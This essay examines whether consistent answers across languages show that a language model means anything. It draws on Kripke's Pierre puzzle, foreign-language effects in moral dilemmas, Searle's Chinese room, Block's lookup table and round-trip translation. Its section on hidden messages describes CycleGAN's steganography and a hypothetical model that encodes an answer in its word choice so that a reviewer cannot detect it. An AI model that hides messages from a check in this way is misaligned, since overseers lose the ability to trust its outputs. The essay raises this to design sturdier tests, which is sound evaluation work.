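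If the reasons are stable but the verdicts are not, the system may use "wrong" the way people use "tall". Two people can agree about everyone's height but disagree about whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall. A model could likewise rank actions morally in the same order in both languages but draw the line for "wrong" in different places. Its comparisons would then be language-equivariant even though its yes/no answers were not, and Todd's short test would miss the stable part of its moral view.

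The evidence for this fairly reassuring result is mixed. Li and colleagues also describe cases in which the model's reasons changed. In one, a woman finds out that her brother has a secret daughter and tells their parents. When both the story and the reasoning were in English, the model blamed her for betraying her brother's privacy. When both were in Chinese, it excused her because she had acted "out of concern for family truth and responsibility". Li and colleagues chose these cases because the reasons had changed so much, so the cases do not show how common such changes are. They do show that an average over hundreds of dilemmas can look stable even when the reasons in particular dilemmas are reversed.

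### Three readings of a changed verdict

Suppose a model says that an action is wrong in English and acceptable in Chinese. There are at least three ways to understand this.

- **Noise:** the model has no settled verdict, and its answer could have gone either way in either language.
- **Different values:** the model gives more weight to loyalty, say, when it works in Chinese.
- **Different situations:** the model has one set of values, but the language leads it to imagine different circumstances.

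Noise probably causes many of the changes in verdict, but not all. Li and colleagues kept the language of the story fixed and compared 13,017 pairs of verdicts that differed only in the language of the reasoning. Of these, 2,518 pairs disagreed, and in 68 percent of the disagreements the model assigned blame in English but not in Chinese. Noise alone would produce about as many changes in each direction. Even if the other 32 percent were all noise, and noise caused an equal number of changes in the opposite direction, it would account for at most 64 percent of the disagreements.

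A tester could find out whether a model has a settled verdict on a dilemma by asking it each version 20 times. If the model answers that the act is wrong 11 times in English and 9 times in Chinese, it has no settled verdict in either language. If it gives that answer 19 times in English and twice in Chinese, it has a definite verdict in each language, and the two conflict. Todd's procedure collects only one answer per version, and that pair of answers could look the same in both cases.

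The evidence does not favour the idea that a model learns the values of each language's speakers, which is often combined with the idea that it holds different values in different languages. Farid and colleagues compared models' verdicts on a set of dilemmas with those of native speakers of each language. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.75 in English but only 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Some of this gap may come from responses without a readable verdict, such as a Hindi response in one of their published examples. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared moral ratings across nine languages. Ratings varied no more on 15 stories in which the quality of a country's institutions should matter than on 9 in which it should not. These results count against models learning speakers' values more than against models holding different values in different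 languages, because a model could value loyalty more in Hindi than in English without matching any community of Hindi speakers.

A better test of whether the model's values differ between languages would use new dilemmas. The tester could write a series in which loyalty to a relative conflicts with fairness to a stranger, with the harm to the stranger increasing at each step. If the model values loyalty more in Chinese, it should keep siding with the relative at greater levels of harm than it does in English, whether the story is about money, jobs or secrets. The tester could also ask which of two actions is worse, because a model that is only more lenient in Chinese should give the same answer in both languages.

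Some examples suggest that language changes the situation a model takes itself to be judging. In one of the Reddit stories, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her after losing their apartment, not to shower together. The model blamed her in English but excused her in Chinese, partly because sharing a shower "can cause awkwardness in Chinese family culture". Nothing in the original indicates that the family is Chinese. The model seems to have inferred this from the language, much as it might infer from a question in German that the patient lives in Germany.

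Farid and colleagues give an example of a more basic misunderstanding. A person has stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. The model called this explanation reasonable in English, but in Arabic it called the decision unreasonable, saying that the trainer could no longer train effectively and there was no point in continuing with her. That is a good reason to stop, so the model may have misread the decision as one to continue. If so, the two verdicts are about different decisions and don't show a difference in values.

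We cannot tell from the language of the reasoning which of these explanations is right. A model that reads an English story but reasons in Chinese might give loyalty more weight, or it might assume the family is Chinese. Li and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, in a small experiment where they told three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would apply in English. With the usual Chinese prompt, Ernie's verdicts had differed from its English ones on half of 30 stories. With the new instruction, they differed on 37 percent. For Qwen and Claude, the reported percentages correspond to an improvement of one story each, too little to support a conclusion. The instruction also did not control what the models assumed about the people in the stories.

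A tester could control for that by asking the model factual questions about the story in each language before asking for a verdict, such as where the family lives, who owns the house and what the narrator decided. Where the answers differ, the tester would add the missing facts to both versions and ask for the verdict again. If the woman in the shower story lives in Ohio in both versions and the verdicts now match, the language had changed the facts the model assumed. If the factual answers all match and the verdict still goes against her only in English, the tester can use the comparisons and the series of new dilemmas to find out whether the model's priorities have changed or only its severity.

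This procedure is less simple than Todd's proposal. It also depends on the model's answers to the factual questions, which must themselves mean the same in both languages. But these answers are much easier to check than moral verdicts, because the tester can compare them with the text of the story.

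## Whether inconsistent answers show that nothing is meant

According to the necessity claim, a system that gives conflicting answers to a question and its translation does not mean anything stable by those answers. Ohmer and colleagues come close to this view by treating consistency as a necessary criterion for grasping meaning. If the claim follows from what meaning is, it should also hold for people, whose conflicting answers philosophers and psychologists have studied.

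### Pierre's two cities

Kripke's *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979) describes Pierre, who grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a beautiful city called "Londres" and says "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to a run-down part of London and picks up English from his neighbours, without translating. He now says "London is not pretty", but he stands by his French sentence because he thinks Londres is a different city.

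Kripke derives a contradiction from two principles that people rely on constantly without stating them.

- Disquotation: if a normal speaker of English sincerely assents to "p" after reflection, that speaker believes that p.
- Translation: if a sentence is true in one language, any translation of it into another language is true in that language.

Here "p" stands for any English sentence without ambiguities or words like "you", which refer to different people on different occasions. A normal speaker uses the words in the standard way, and the other conditions rule out lies, jokes and slips. French has its own disquotation principle. The derivation then runs as follows:

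1. Pierre sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie" after reflection.
2. By the French disquotation principle, *Pierre croit que Londres est jolie*.
3. By the translation principle, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
4. Pierre also sincerely assents to "London is not pretty" after reflection.
5. By the English disquotation principle, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

So Pierre has contradictory beliefs. But Sider, in *Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, lists another plausible principle, that people competent at logic do not believe contradictions. Pierre may be a brilliant logician, but he still could not find his mistake by thinking harder, because he lacks a piece of information.

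A stronger disquotation principle makes the problem worse. Under this principle, normal speakers who are not holding back will assent to "p" if and only if they believe that p. Pierre does not assent to "London is pretty", so we must conclude that he does not believe that London is pretty. This time we contradict ourselves, because we concluded in line 3 that he does believe it.

Each of the obvious solutions has a problem. If we disregard what Pierre now says in French, we have to say that he changed his mind when he moved, although he has retracted nothing. It is also hard to disregard what he says in English. Kripke asks us to imagine that an electric shock wipes out Pierre's memories of France and French. Pierre would then be just like his neighbours, who believe that London is not pretty. But losing memories cannot give him a new belief, so he must have believed this before the shock.

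The puzzle can also arise within one language. In another of Kripke's examples, Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and accepts "Paderewski had musical talent". Later he hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski. Peter doubts that politicians are musical, so he accepts "Paderewski had no musical talent", not realizing that the two were the same man. A tester who asked Peter the same question after a conversation about concerts and again after one about politics could get opposite answers, and might attribute the difference to chance.

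### Replies to the puzzle

In *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, the philosopher David Lewis (1981) accepts both reports of Pierre's beliefs but still considers Pierre consistent. He imagines a world where London has decayed and Bristol has become beautiful and been renamed after a Sir Ogdred Londer, so the French call it "Londres". Everything Pierre believes would be true in that world, so his beliefs do not conflict. But London is ugly there, so "London is pretty" cannot be an exact statement of what he believes. Lewis concludes that the words after "believes that" do not always give the content of a belief, though he does not fully explain what they do instead.

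In *À Propos de Pierre, Does He . . . or Doesn't He?*, Nathan Salmón (2023) defends the view that a name contributes only the thing it names to the meaning of a sentence. On this view, Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it is not. He is still rational because he thinks of the proposition that London is pretty in two ways, which Salmón calls guises, and does not recognize that they present the same proposition. In the earlier *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, Salmón faults the stronger disquotation principle for allowing us to infer a lack of belief from a lack of assent.

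A follower of Frege can say instead that the two names have different senses for Pierre, so he accepts one thought and rejects another. Graeme Forbes (1994) defends a view of this kind. According to the abstract in The Logic Museum's online bibliography, he argues that the puzzle is only about the trouble other people have reporting a confused person's beliefs.

Kripke had already objected to the simplest version of this view, that the sense of a name is a description. Pierre might describe both Londres and London as the capital of England and the home of Buckingham Palace, and still think they were two cities, as long as he thought "Angleterre" and "England" were two countries. This limits what a tester can learn from follow-up questions. Pierre's French and English answers about the country and the palace would match, and only the question about beauty would reveal a problem.

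On all three replies, Pierre means something by both sentences. He would also give the same answers tomorrow, so what he means is stable. His case therefore refutes the strict form of the necessity claim. It does not show that every conflict involves meaning, since a coin marked "yes" on one side and "no" on the other can also produce conflicting answers.

### Pierre takes the language test

Suppose a professional translator turns "Is London pretty?" into "Londres est-elle jolie ?" Pierre answers "no" to the first and "oui" to the second, so he fails the test with external translation. McGinn points out in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)* that someone like Pierre could want to visit Londres and want not to visit London. His English and French answers to a practical question such as "Should I visit London?" could then conflict too.

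Pierre would probably pass if he translated the question himself. He has no reason to translate "London" as "Londres", so he might keep the English name and ask himself "London est-elle jolie ?" He would answer "non", which matches his answer in English. This result is fairer to his reasoning, but an observer who relied on his translations would conclude that he was talking about two places. To find out that both names stand for London, the observer would need other evidence, such as how Pierre learned each name.

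Kripke considers a similar rule that would forbid translators from replacing a foreign name with an English one. The best available report would then be "Pierre believes that Londres is pretty", which Kripke calls a "word salad" of English and French. The rule would also have to cover many ordinary nouns, because someone who learned *lapin* in France and "rabbit" in England might think the words named two similar species.

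The choice of design is therefore a trade-off. A tester who uses external translation keeps track of what the words stand for, but may blame the speaker for a contradiction that the speaker has no way to notice. Self-translation avoids this unfairness, but it can hide that two words stand for the same thing.

Even a correct translation into another language and back can replace one name with another. Hebrew has two names for Germany, "Ashkenaz" and "Germaniah", and both become "Germany" in English. A question that uses "Ashkenaz" can therefore come back with "Germaniah" instead, and a Hebrew speaker who thinks these are two countries may answer it differently.

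Pierre doesn't know that "London" and "Londres" name the same city, but a language model's conflicting answers often can't be explained this way. A model that translates "London" as "Londres" has treated the names as equivalent, even if it still gives conflicting answers. Kripke contrasts Pierre with someone who says that Jones is a doctor but not a physician. That person either misunderstands one of the words or could find the mistake by thinking about it. GPT-3.5's conflicting answers in the study by Ohmer and colleagues look more like the doctor and physician case, because its translations were mostly good. People who understand a question in both languages and still answer it differently would be a closer human comparison than Pierre.

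### The foreign-language effect

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, looked for such differences with the footbridge dilemma. A small train will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man off a bridge onto the track to block it. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel to read the dilemma either in their native language or in a foreign language they had learned. They checked the translations by translating them back, and excluded people who had not understood the story. Of those who read the dilemma in their native language, 20 percent said they would push the man, compared with 33 percent of those who read it in a foreign language.

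The second experiment involved 725 native speakers of Spanish or English who had learned the other language. The difference was larger, with 18 percent willing to push the man when asked in their native language and 44 percent when asked in the foreign one. Both groups were more willing in their foreign language, so the cause was not something particular to Spanish or English.

Poor comprehension could produce a similar result, because guessing would move the figure from 18 percent towards 50. To test this, Costa and colleagues gave the same participants a version in which they could save the five by diverting the train onto a track where it would kill one person. In their native language, 81 percent would divert it. Guessing would have lowered that figure in the foreign language, but it was 80 percent. The researchers suggest that a foreign language weakens people's emotional reaction to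 the idea of pushing someone to his death.

Each person answered in only one language, so the experiment did not show any individual giving inconsistent answers. But the groups were comparable, so the 26-point difference implies that at least about 26 percent of such people would answer differently in the other language. Their consistency score on the footbridge dilemma could therefore be at most about 74 percent.

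*The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* reports a similar gap among Italian speakers. When the dilemma was in Italian, 12.8 percent approved of pushing the man, compared with 40 percent when it was in German or English. But later research supports a smaller effect. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 9,672 people and found a fairly small average effect of 0.32 standard deviations for dilemmas like the footbridge. It found no reliable effect for less personal dilemmas, such as diverting the train.

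Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making depends on language*, combined 91 experiments on moral dilemmas and other decisions, such as choices about risk. On average, using a foreign language multiplied the odds of the utilitarian or less biased choice by 1.34. That would raise a rate of 18 percent to about 23 percent, not 44. The results also varied so much that a new experiment could easily find no effect or the opposite effect.

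The cause is uncertain too. Del Maschio and colleagues describe an experiment in which Italian and Venetian, a regional language of Italy, produced similar emotional responses but different decisions. One alternative explanation is that people learn social norms mainly in their native language and recall them less readily in another.

Language may also affect how settled a decision is. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* reports no clear difference in what people decided, but the odds that they would reverse their decision were more than twice as high in the foreign language.

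### A change of wording in one language

People also give conflicting answers in their native language. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of this group, 72 percent chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Of this group, only 22 percent chose the first programme, although both versions described the same outcomes.

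By the same reasoning as before, the consistency score for these two wordings could be at most 50 percent, but few people would conclude that the participants meant nothing by their choices. Someone could object that the wordings are not quite equivalent, because "200 people will be saved" leaves open whether others will survive.

Differences of this kind, known as framing effects, tend to be weaker in a foreign language. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026) reviews experiments in which they shrank or disappeared. People can therefore be more consistent across wordings in a language they learned at school than in their native language. Consistency doesn't measure how much people mean by their answers, because it would be absurd to say that they mean more in the foreign language.

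### What a mismatch is evidence of

A mismatch can still count against meaning without ruling it out. Todd draws no conclusion from a mismatch, but if a match makes it more likely that a system means something, as it does under the evidence claim, a mismatch must make it at least slightly less likely.

How strongly a mismatch counts against meaning depends on how often people, who do mean something, give conflicting answers to the same question. A system that answers by tossing a coin will conflict with itself half the time when there are two options. In Costa and colleagues' second experiment, at least 26 percent of people would give conflicting answers to the footbridge dilemma, so one mismatch would reduce the odds that a system means something by no more than about half (0.26 ÷ 0.50 = 0.52). At least half of people would do so on the disease problem, so a mismatch there would be no evidence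 against meaning. If only 2 percent of bilingual people gave conflicting answers about the capital of France, a mismatch on that question would divide the odds by 25.

The human cases also suggest more specific explanations for a mismatch. The speaker may not know some fact, as in Pierre's case. Changing the language or wording may shift the emphasis, for example from the number of lives saved to the act of pushing someone. Or the speaker may have competing dispositions and no settled answer, which would explain why people reverse their decisions. Any of these could cause models' moral verdicts to change between languages.

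A tester can begin to tell the causes of inconsistent answers apart by supplying relevant information and asking again. If someone tells Pierre that Londres is London, he will give up one of his two claims. A person who learns that the two disease problems have the same outcomes may change one answer or may remain torn. A changed answer is only weak evidence, because some systems back down whenever a user challenges them. The tester should therefore also supply irrelevant information, such as telling Pierre that Lyon is in France, which should not change his mind about London.

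### How much inconsistency is too much

The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how someone could interpret a speaker of a completely unknown language. What the speaker says depends on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes, and at first the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right and consistent, by the interpreter's own standards, and works out the meanings on that basis. He thought interpretation required this assumption, because if an interpretation makes nearly all of a speaker's beliefs false or contradictory, there is little reason to think it has correctly identified what those beliefs are about.

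Kripke objects to simple versions of the principle of charity, which tell the interpreter to maximize agreement. The most charitable translation of "Londres" might be the name of some prettier city, since this would remove Pierre's contradiction, but Pierre is talking about London. A more careful interpreter can accept Pierre's contradiction because it has a good explanation.

The principle of charity does not set a minimum consistency score, because it matters which answers are inconsistent. Suppose a speaker's English and German answers conflict over whether London is pretty, but agree about which country it is in and which river runs through it. The agreement helps to show which city the conflict is about. If the speaker's English and German answers to questions about London agreed no more often than chance on any subject, an interpreter would have little reason to think the answers were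 about London.

A very low score can be easy to explain. Someone who had learned the German words for "yes" and "no" the wrong way round would score 0 percent on yes/no questions because of that single misunderstanding. A score near 50 percent, with no pattern in the failures, is harder to reconcile with a single set of beliefs.

Even that score would not show that the answers mean nothing. Suppose one stranger answers all the English questions and another answers all the German ones. They might agree on controversial moral questions no more often than chance, although both mean what they say. A single system could be divided in the same way, and a tester could check this by rewording the questions within each language. If the answers stayed the same across paraphrases in each language, the system would have a stable view in each. There would be good reason to deny that the system means anything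 stable by its answers only if they also varied without any pattern within each language.

The models in recent studies are well short of this point. For example, the nine models that Li and colleagues tested gave matching verdicts in English and Chinese on most moral dilemmas. An interpreter therefore has plenty of agreement to help make sense of the mismatches, though that agreement could have causes other than meaning.

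## How a system could pass without meaning anything

Todd's argument depends on the premise that a system that meant nothing by its answers would seldom give matching answers in two languages. But it is not hard to think of systems that mean nothing and would still match often. Most of them exploit a specific weakness in the test that the tester can fix.

### Always answering "yes"

A program that prints "yes" after every English question and "ja" after every German one scores 100 percent for consistency. Todd's test only compares answers to questions that mean the same thing, so it doesn't check whether the answer changes when the meaning does.

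Image classifiers have had a similar fault. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call a classifier too sensitive if an irrelevant change to a picture alters its answer, and too invariant if a relevant change does not. To demonstrate excessive invariance, they built a network that could run backwards. Its last layer held scores for 1,000 kinds of object and all the other information about the picture, but only the scores determined the answer. The researchers combined the scores from one picture with the other information from a second, and ran the network backwards to produce a new picture. If the scores came from a picture of a dog and the rest from a picture of a ship, the new picture would look like a ship to a person, but the network would give it exactly the same 1,000 scores as the picture of the dog.

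Jacobsen and colleagues blamed the usual training method, which rewards a network for finding enough clues to pick the right label but not for using all the relevant ones. A follow-up paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), found that classifiers trained to ignore small changes were more prone to this fault than ordinary ones. These networks are old and much simpler than language models, but they show why a tester should not choose between systems by consistency alone, because the most consistent system may be one that ignores details that matter.

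The obvious fix, as in Gu and Chen's logic questions, is to add a German question whose answer should be the opposite of the English one. The system passes only if it gives the same answer to the English question and its translation, and a different answer to the opposite question. The program that always says "yes" now scores 0 percent, and a system that tosses a coin scores 25 percent instead of 50.

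A program that looks for key words could still do well. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?", because "father" ranked above "everybody" in its list of key words. A programmer could make it language-equivariant by translating the list and the replies into German. It would then respond differently to different remarks and give matching replies in both languages, without any grasp of what a father is. To catch such a program, the tester needs questions that use the same words but have different answers, such as "Is a father older than his son?" and "Is a son older than his father?"

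### Two separate memories

A system could also have two unconnected memories, one for English and one for German. Suppose each is just a list of questions and answers, each answers 90 percent of yes/no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. The table compares this system, over 1,000 questions, with one that uses a single memory for both languages and repeats 90 percent of its errors from one language in the other.

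| | Two memories | One shared store |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 810 | 890 |
| Only the English answer right | 90 | 10 |
| Only the German answer right | 90 | 10 |
| Both answers wrong | 10 | 90 |
| **Answers that match** | **820** | **980** |

The two memories have a consistency score of 82 percent, although neither influences the other. The difference between the systems is much clearer when the English answer is wrong. The German answer then repeats the error 10 percent of the time with two memories and 90 percent of the time with a shared store, so a shared error multiplies the odds that the system has a shared store by 9. When the English answer is right, the German answer is also right 90 percent of the time with two memories and about 99 percent of the time with a shared store, so a shared success multiplies those odds by only 1.1.

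By this standard, the results for real models are mixed. GPT-3.5 repeated its errors less reliably than its correct answers, while GPT-5 usually chose the same wrong option in Persian and English.

Shared errors can have other causes, however. Many speakers of both English and German believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, so two separate memories could each contain this mistake. A shared error is better evidence when few people make it. Questions with many possible wrong answers also help, because any two errors on a yes/no question must match. On moral questions, a tester can look for unusual answers. If a system answers in both English and German that surprise parties are wrong, it is unlikely to have learned this separately from each language's texts.

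A more direct test is to give the system a new fact in one language and ask about it in the other. The tester could say in English that an invented village has moved its market to Tuesday, then ask in German when the market is held. A system with unconnected memories for the two languages would fail. If the fact is in the prompt, a pass shows that a language model can use an English text to answer a German question. To find out whether its long-term memory is shared between the languages, a developer would have to train it on the English sentence, then ask the German question without that sentence in the prompt.

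Even a shared store is not enough for meaning, since a single list of answers labelled in English and German would repeat its errors in both languages. The test rules out only one explanation of the matches.

### Errors that cancel

People who cannot read a foreign language often check a machine translation by having the program translate it back. Somers (2005) shows in *Round-Trip Translation* that a useless translation can pass this check. An online program translated "tit for tat" into the meaningless Portuguese *melharuco para o tat*, and then translated that back into "tit for tat".

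Somers also had five free online programs translate four texts and translate the results back. On a standard measure of overlapping words and phrases, the quality of the first translation was almost unrelated to the quality of the round trip, with a correlation of −0.04. A different measure gave 0.61, which Somers also considered too low to be useful. Programs of that time translated word by word when they could not analyse a sentence, and reversing the process brought back much the same words. Somers acknowledged that human judges might give a different result. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) reports that a later study using human judges found a significant positive correlation.

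Round trips are more useful with recent models, at least for comparing one model with another. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found that round-trip scores ranked six openly available models in nearly the same order as users did, with a correlation of 0.94. The sample is small, since the six were three models, each with and without extended reasoning. Skorobogat and colleagues also accept that a correct round trip does not guarantee that the translations in between were correct. This limitation matters more for Todd's purpose, because the tester needs to know whether a particular German question means the same as a particular English one.

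Training can make the problem worse. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, planted errors in translated manuals for farm machinery and had a small language model translate the manuals back into English. One error, in a Finnish manual, changed the statement that a tractor "must" be heavier than the machine to say that it "should" be. Training the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer raised its translation score from 80.0 to 84.9. But the share of planted errors still visible in the English, excluding deleted conditions, fell from 87 to 67 percent. For changes from "must" to something weaker, it fell from 94 to 30 percent. The model had learned the manufacturer's usual English wording and often wrote that instead of translating the altered text.

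In Todd's test, the same system writes the German question and reads it, so its errors can cancel much as they do in a round trip, even though the question never goes back into English. Suppose the system translates "must" with a German word that means "may", then treats that word as if it meant "must". Its answers will match, although a German reader would say the two questions differ. The error matters if the tester wants to know what the system means by ordinary German, because a German speaker who asked whether something is allowed would get an answer about whether it is required. It might not matter to a tester who only wants to know whether the system uses its own words consistently.

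Oksanen found that comparing the two versions directly worked better. The same small model, trained to read the English and the translation together and report differences, detected 90 percent of the planted errors, up from 22 percent before training. Most of its alerts about real Finnish translations were false, so it isn't ready to replace a human reviewer. Still, a tester could use a separate checker like this to flag doubtful pairs of questions for a bilingual person to read.

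### Hidden messages

A system can also pass by hiding information in its translation. CycleGAN, an image program from 2017, learned to turn aerial photographs into street maps and maps into photographs. In training, its pictures had to look realistic, and a photograph turned into a map and back had to match the original.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that the reconstructed photographs were too good. One original showed a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The map showed only solid grey there, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. A map does not normally record such details, and a great many photographs could correspond to the same map. When the researchers increased the contrast, they found faint patterns in areas of the map that had looked empty. CycleGAN was storing the missing details there. (Steganography is the practice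 of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.)

The hidden patterns were fragile. Random changes of about three brightness levels out of 256, too small for a person to see, did nearly as much damage to the reconstruction as larger ones. Saving the map as a JPEG file, which discards some fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. The researchers could add a faint pattern to almost any map and make the program produce any photograph they chose.

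A language model could similarly encode its answer in its choice of words. While translating a question into German, it might answer it in English first, then write *Firma* for "company" if the answer was "yes" and *Unternehmen* if it was "no". Both are good translations, so a bilingual reviewer would see nothing wrong. When the model received the German question, it could read the answer from that one word and ignore the rest. CycleGAN developed its code because training rewarded successful round trips, and a language model would be unlikely to develop one unless training rewarded matching answers.

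The damage from JPEG compression suggests a way to improve the test. Before asking the German question, the tester can have a person or another system reword it. Rewording should preserve the meaning but disrupt a code that depends on particular words. It would also expose some cancelling errors, since no Portuguese speaker could reword *melharuco para o tat*.

### The Chinese room with two rule books

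Some philosophers think a system could pass all these checks and still mean nothing. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines being locked in a room and given pages of Chinese, which he cannot read. An English rule book tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to those he receives, identifying them only by shape. He does not know that the pages contain stories and questions. One story might describe a man who is served a burned hamburger and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, Searle sends out the Chinese for "no". To people outside, his answers look like those of a native speaker, but he understands none of them.

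Searle's original example already includes a comparison between languages. The people outside the room also give him stories and questions in English, and his answers in English and Chinese are equally good. If the stories were the same, his answers would usually match, although he understands only the English.

We can remove understanding from both sides of Todd's test by giving someone who reads only English a rule book for Chinese, another for German, and a third for translating between them. If the people who wrote the books were careful, the answers would match, and they would differ where the questions differed in meaning. Meaning would help explain the matches, but only what the stories and questions meant to those writers.

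The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the person is only part of a larger system, which as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that the person could memorize the rule book and work outdoors. The person would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders can reply that the person would contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thinks this is absurd, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But the two sides disagree about whether following enough rules of the right kind could amount to knowing what a word refers to, so neither can assume its answer. The person's own report doesn't settle this either, since defenders never claimed that the person would notice the understanding.

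Other critics suggest connecting the program to the world, for example by putting it in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replies that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. Others propose a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a person opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes arranged like those neurons, and says that neither the person nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He accepts that machines can think, since he considers people to be machines, but he denies that running a program is enough.

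According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the argument is directed against functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, not by what it is made of. The claim that consistent answers are evidence of meaning is more modest, since it only requires matching answers to make meaning more likely.

Searle partly agrees with this. He writes that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute mental states to it, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thinks we should withdraw the attribution once we learn that a formal program accounts for the behaviour. We already know that language models run programs, so for Searle their matching answers would not be evidence of meaning. Someone who thinks a program could have meaning can still treat them as evidence. Changing the test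 would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what behaviour can show once we know how the system works.

### Block's lookup table

Block describes an even simpler machine. Programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. The number of these conversations is enormous but finite. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. A version with German conversations could pass Todd's test and every stronger test that fits into an hour.

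Block concludes that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on its internal processing, even if it would behave exactly like a person in every possible situation. The machine's sensible replies come from its programmers' intelligence. The same seems true of meaning, since the machine prints "ja" only because someone stored "ja" at that point in the list. This does not imply that a system has to work like a human brain, and Block says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that Martians are intelligent just because their minds had a different design.

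*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine is unintelligent but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows this. If so, a tester who knew what to look for might expose the machine by asking more questions. But the machine contains every sensible conversation of the permitted length, so it is hard to see which answer would expose it within the hour.

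The size of the table is a better reason not to worry about it in practice. If a person could choose from only 1,000 sentences at each of 27 turns, there would be 1,000²⁷, or 10⁸¹, possible sequences, which is more than the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The machine only has to be possible in principle to refute a definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour. But whether consistent answers are evidence of meaning depends on how likely such a machine is, and nobody could build one.

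Anyone could build a small table that stores the answers to a public set of 500 questions in two languages. The tester should therefore write new questions and choose the rewordings unpredictably. Even then, two systems that agree on every question in a test can differ on others, as Glukhov (2026) points out in *Position*.

### Changing the names

Memorized answers can be consistent without depending on what the tester asked. *Twin Worlds*, the method that swaps names to check whether a model is using a supplied text, addresses a version of this problem. Suppose a tester asks "Who is the CEO of P&G?" and supplies a text that describes the company's products without naming its CEO. A model may give a name anyway, and will probably give the same one if the tester rewords the question.

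The method replaces the names of people, organizations and places with invented ones, and shifts dates by up to ten years. It does this three times, with different names each time, then swaps the original names back into the answers. Another language model judges whether each of the three answers agrees with the original answer. The system declines to answer if the share that agree is below 0.60, so at least two of the three must match the original.

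The researchers compared texts that supported the answer with texts that mentioned the right names but did not support it. The table shows how often GPT-5.1's answers agreed with its original answer under three kinds of change. The last column is the first figure divided by the second, and it shows how strongly agreement indicates that the text supports the answer.

| Change | Text supports the answer | Text does not | Ratio |
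|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 80.4% | 21.5% | 3.7 |
| Other real names | 68.7% | 47.5% | 1.4 |
| The same names, reworded | 81.1% | 80.0% | 1.01 |

Consistency under rewording was high in both cases, so it was almost no evidence that the model was using the text. This is an empirical example of what would happen to Todd's argument if its third premise were false. Real names worked less well than invented ones, probably because the model had also learned things about the real ones.

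One question was which position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season. The only relevant information in the text was that he had spent much of his career as a winger. When the researchers asked the question five times with Bale's name, the model answered "winger" every time. With invented names, it answered "winger" once and twice answered that it had no information, so the method returned no answer.

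On 200 unanswerable questions of this kind, the *Twin Worlds* method declined to answer 71 percent of the time, while a method that checks whether repeated answers agree declined 9 percent of the time. This comparison exaggerates the advantage, because the researchers chose questions on which repeated answers agreed. On a separate set of unanswerable questions not selected for agreement, the figures for GPT-5.1 were 70 and 16 percent. On two sets where the texts usually contained the answer, the *Twin Worlds* method declined at most 0.5 percent of questions.

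Equivariance is harder to achieve by accident than invariance. When the answer is a name, a system cannot pass by ignoring the change of names, and it has almost no chance of guessing "Elian Voss". *Twin Worlds* tests only invariance when the answer is "yes" or "no", because there is no name to swap back. Its experiments used only English. A program that copied whichever name followed "CEO" could sometimes pass without understanding anything.

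Todd could gain the same advantage by asking moral questions whose answers are names. For example, a tester could write "Elian Voss stole money from the firm and Orin Vael found out. Whom should I report?" and then swap the two names. The answer should change from Voss to Vael in both German and English. The tester should also vary the order, as in "Orin Vael found out that Elian Voss stole money from the firm", because otherwise a program that always chose the first name would pass.

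### Conditions for a stronger test

A stronger test would keep Todd's comparison between languages and add these conditions:

- **Contrasting questions.** Each set includes questions with nearly the same words but different answers, and the system passes only if it gets the whole pattern right in both languages.
- **New material.** The tester writes the questions after the system's training has ended and chooses the rewordings at random.
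- **Independent translation checks.** Someone other than the system under test compares the two versions directly, then rewords the translated question before the system sees it.
- **Independent marking.** A fixed rule or a separate judge decides whether two answers match.
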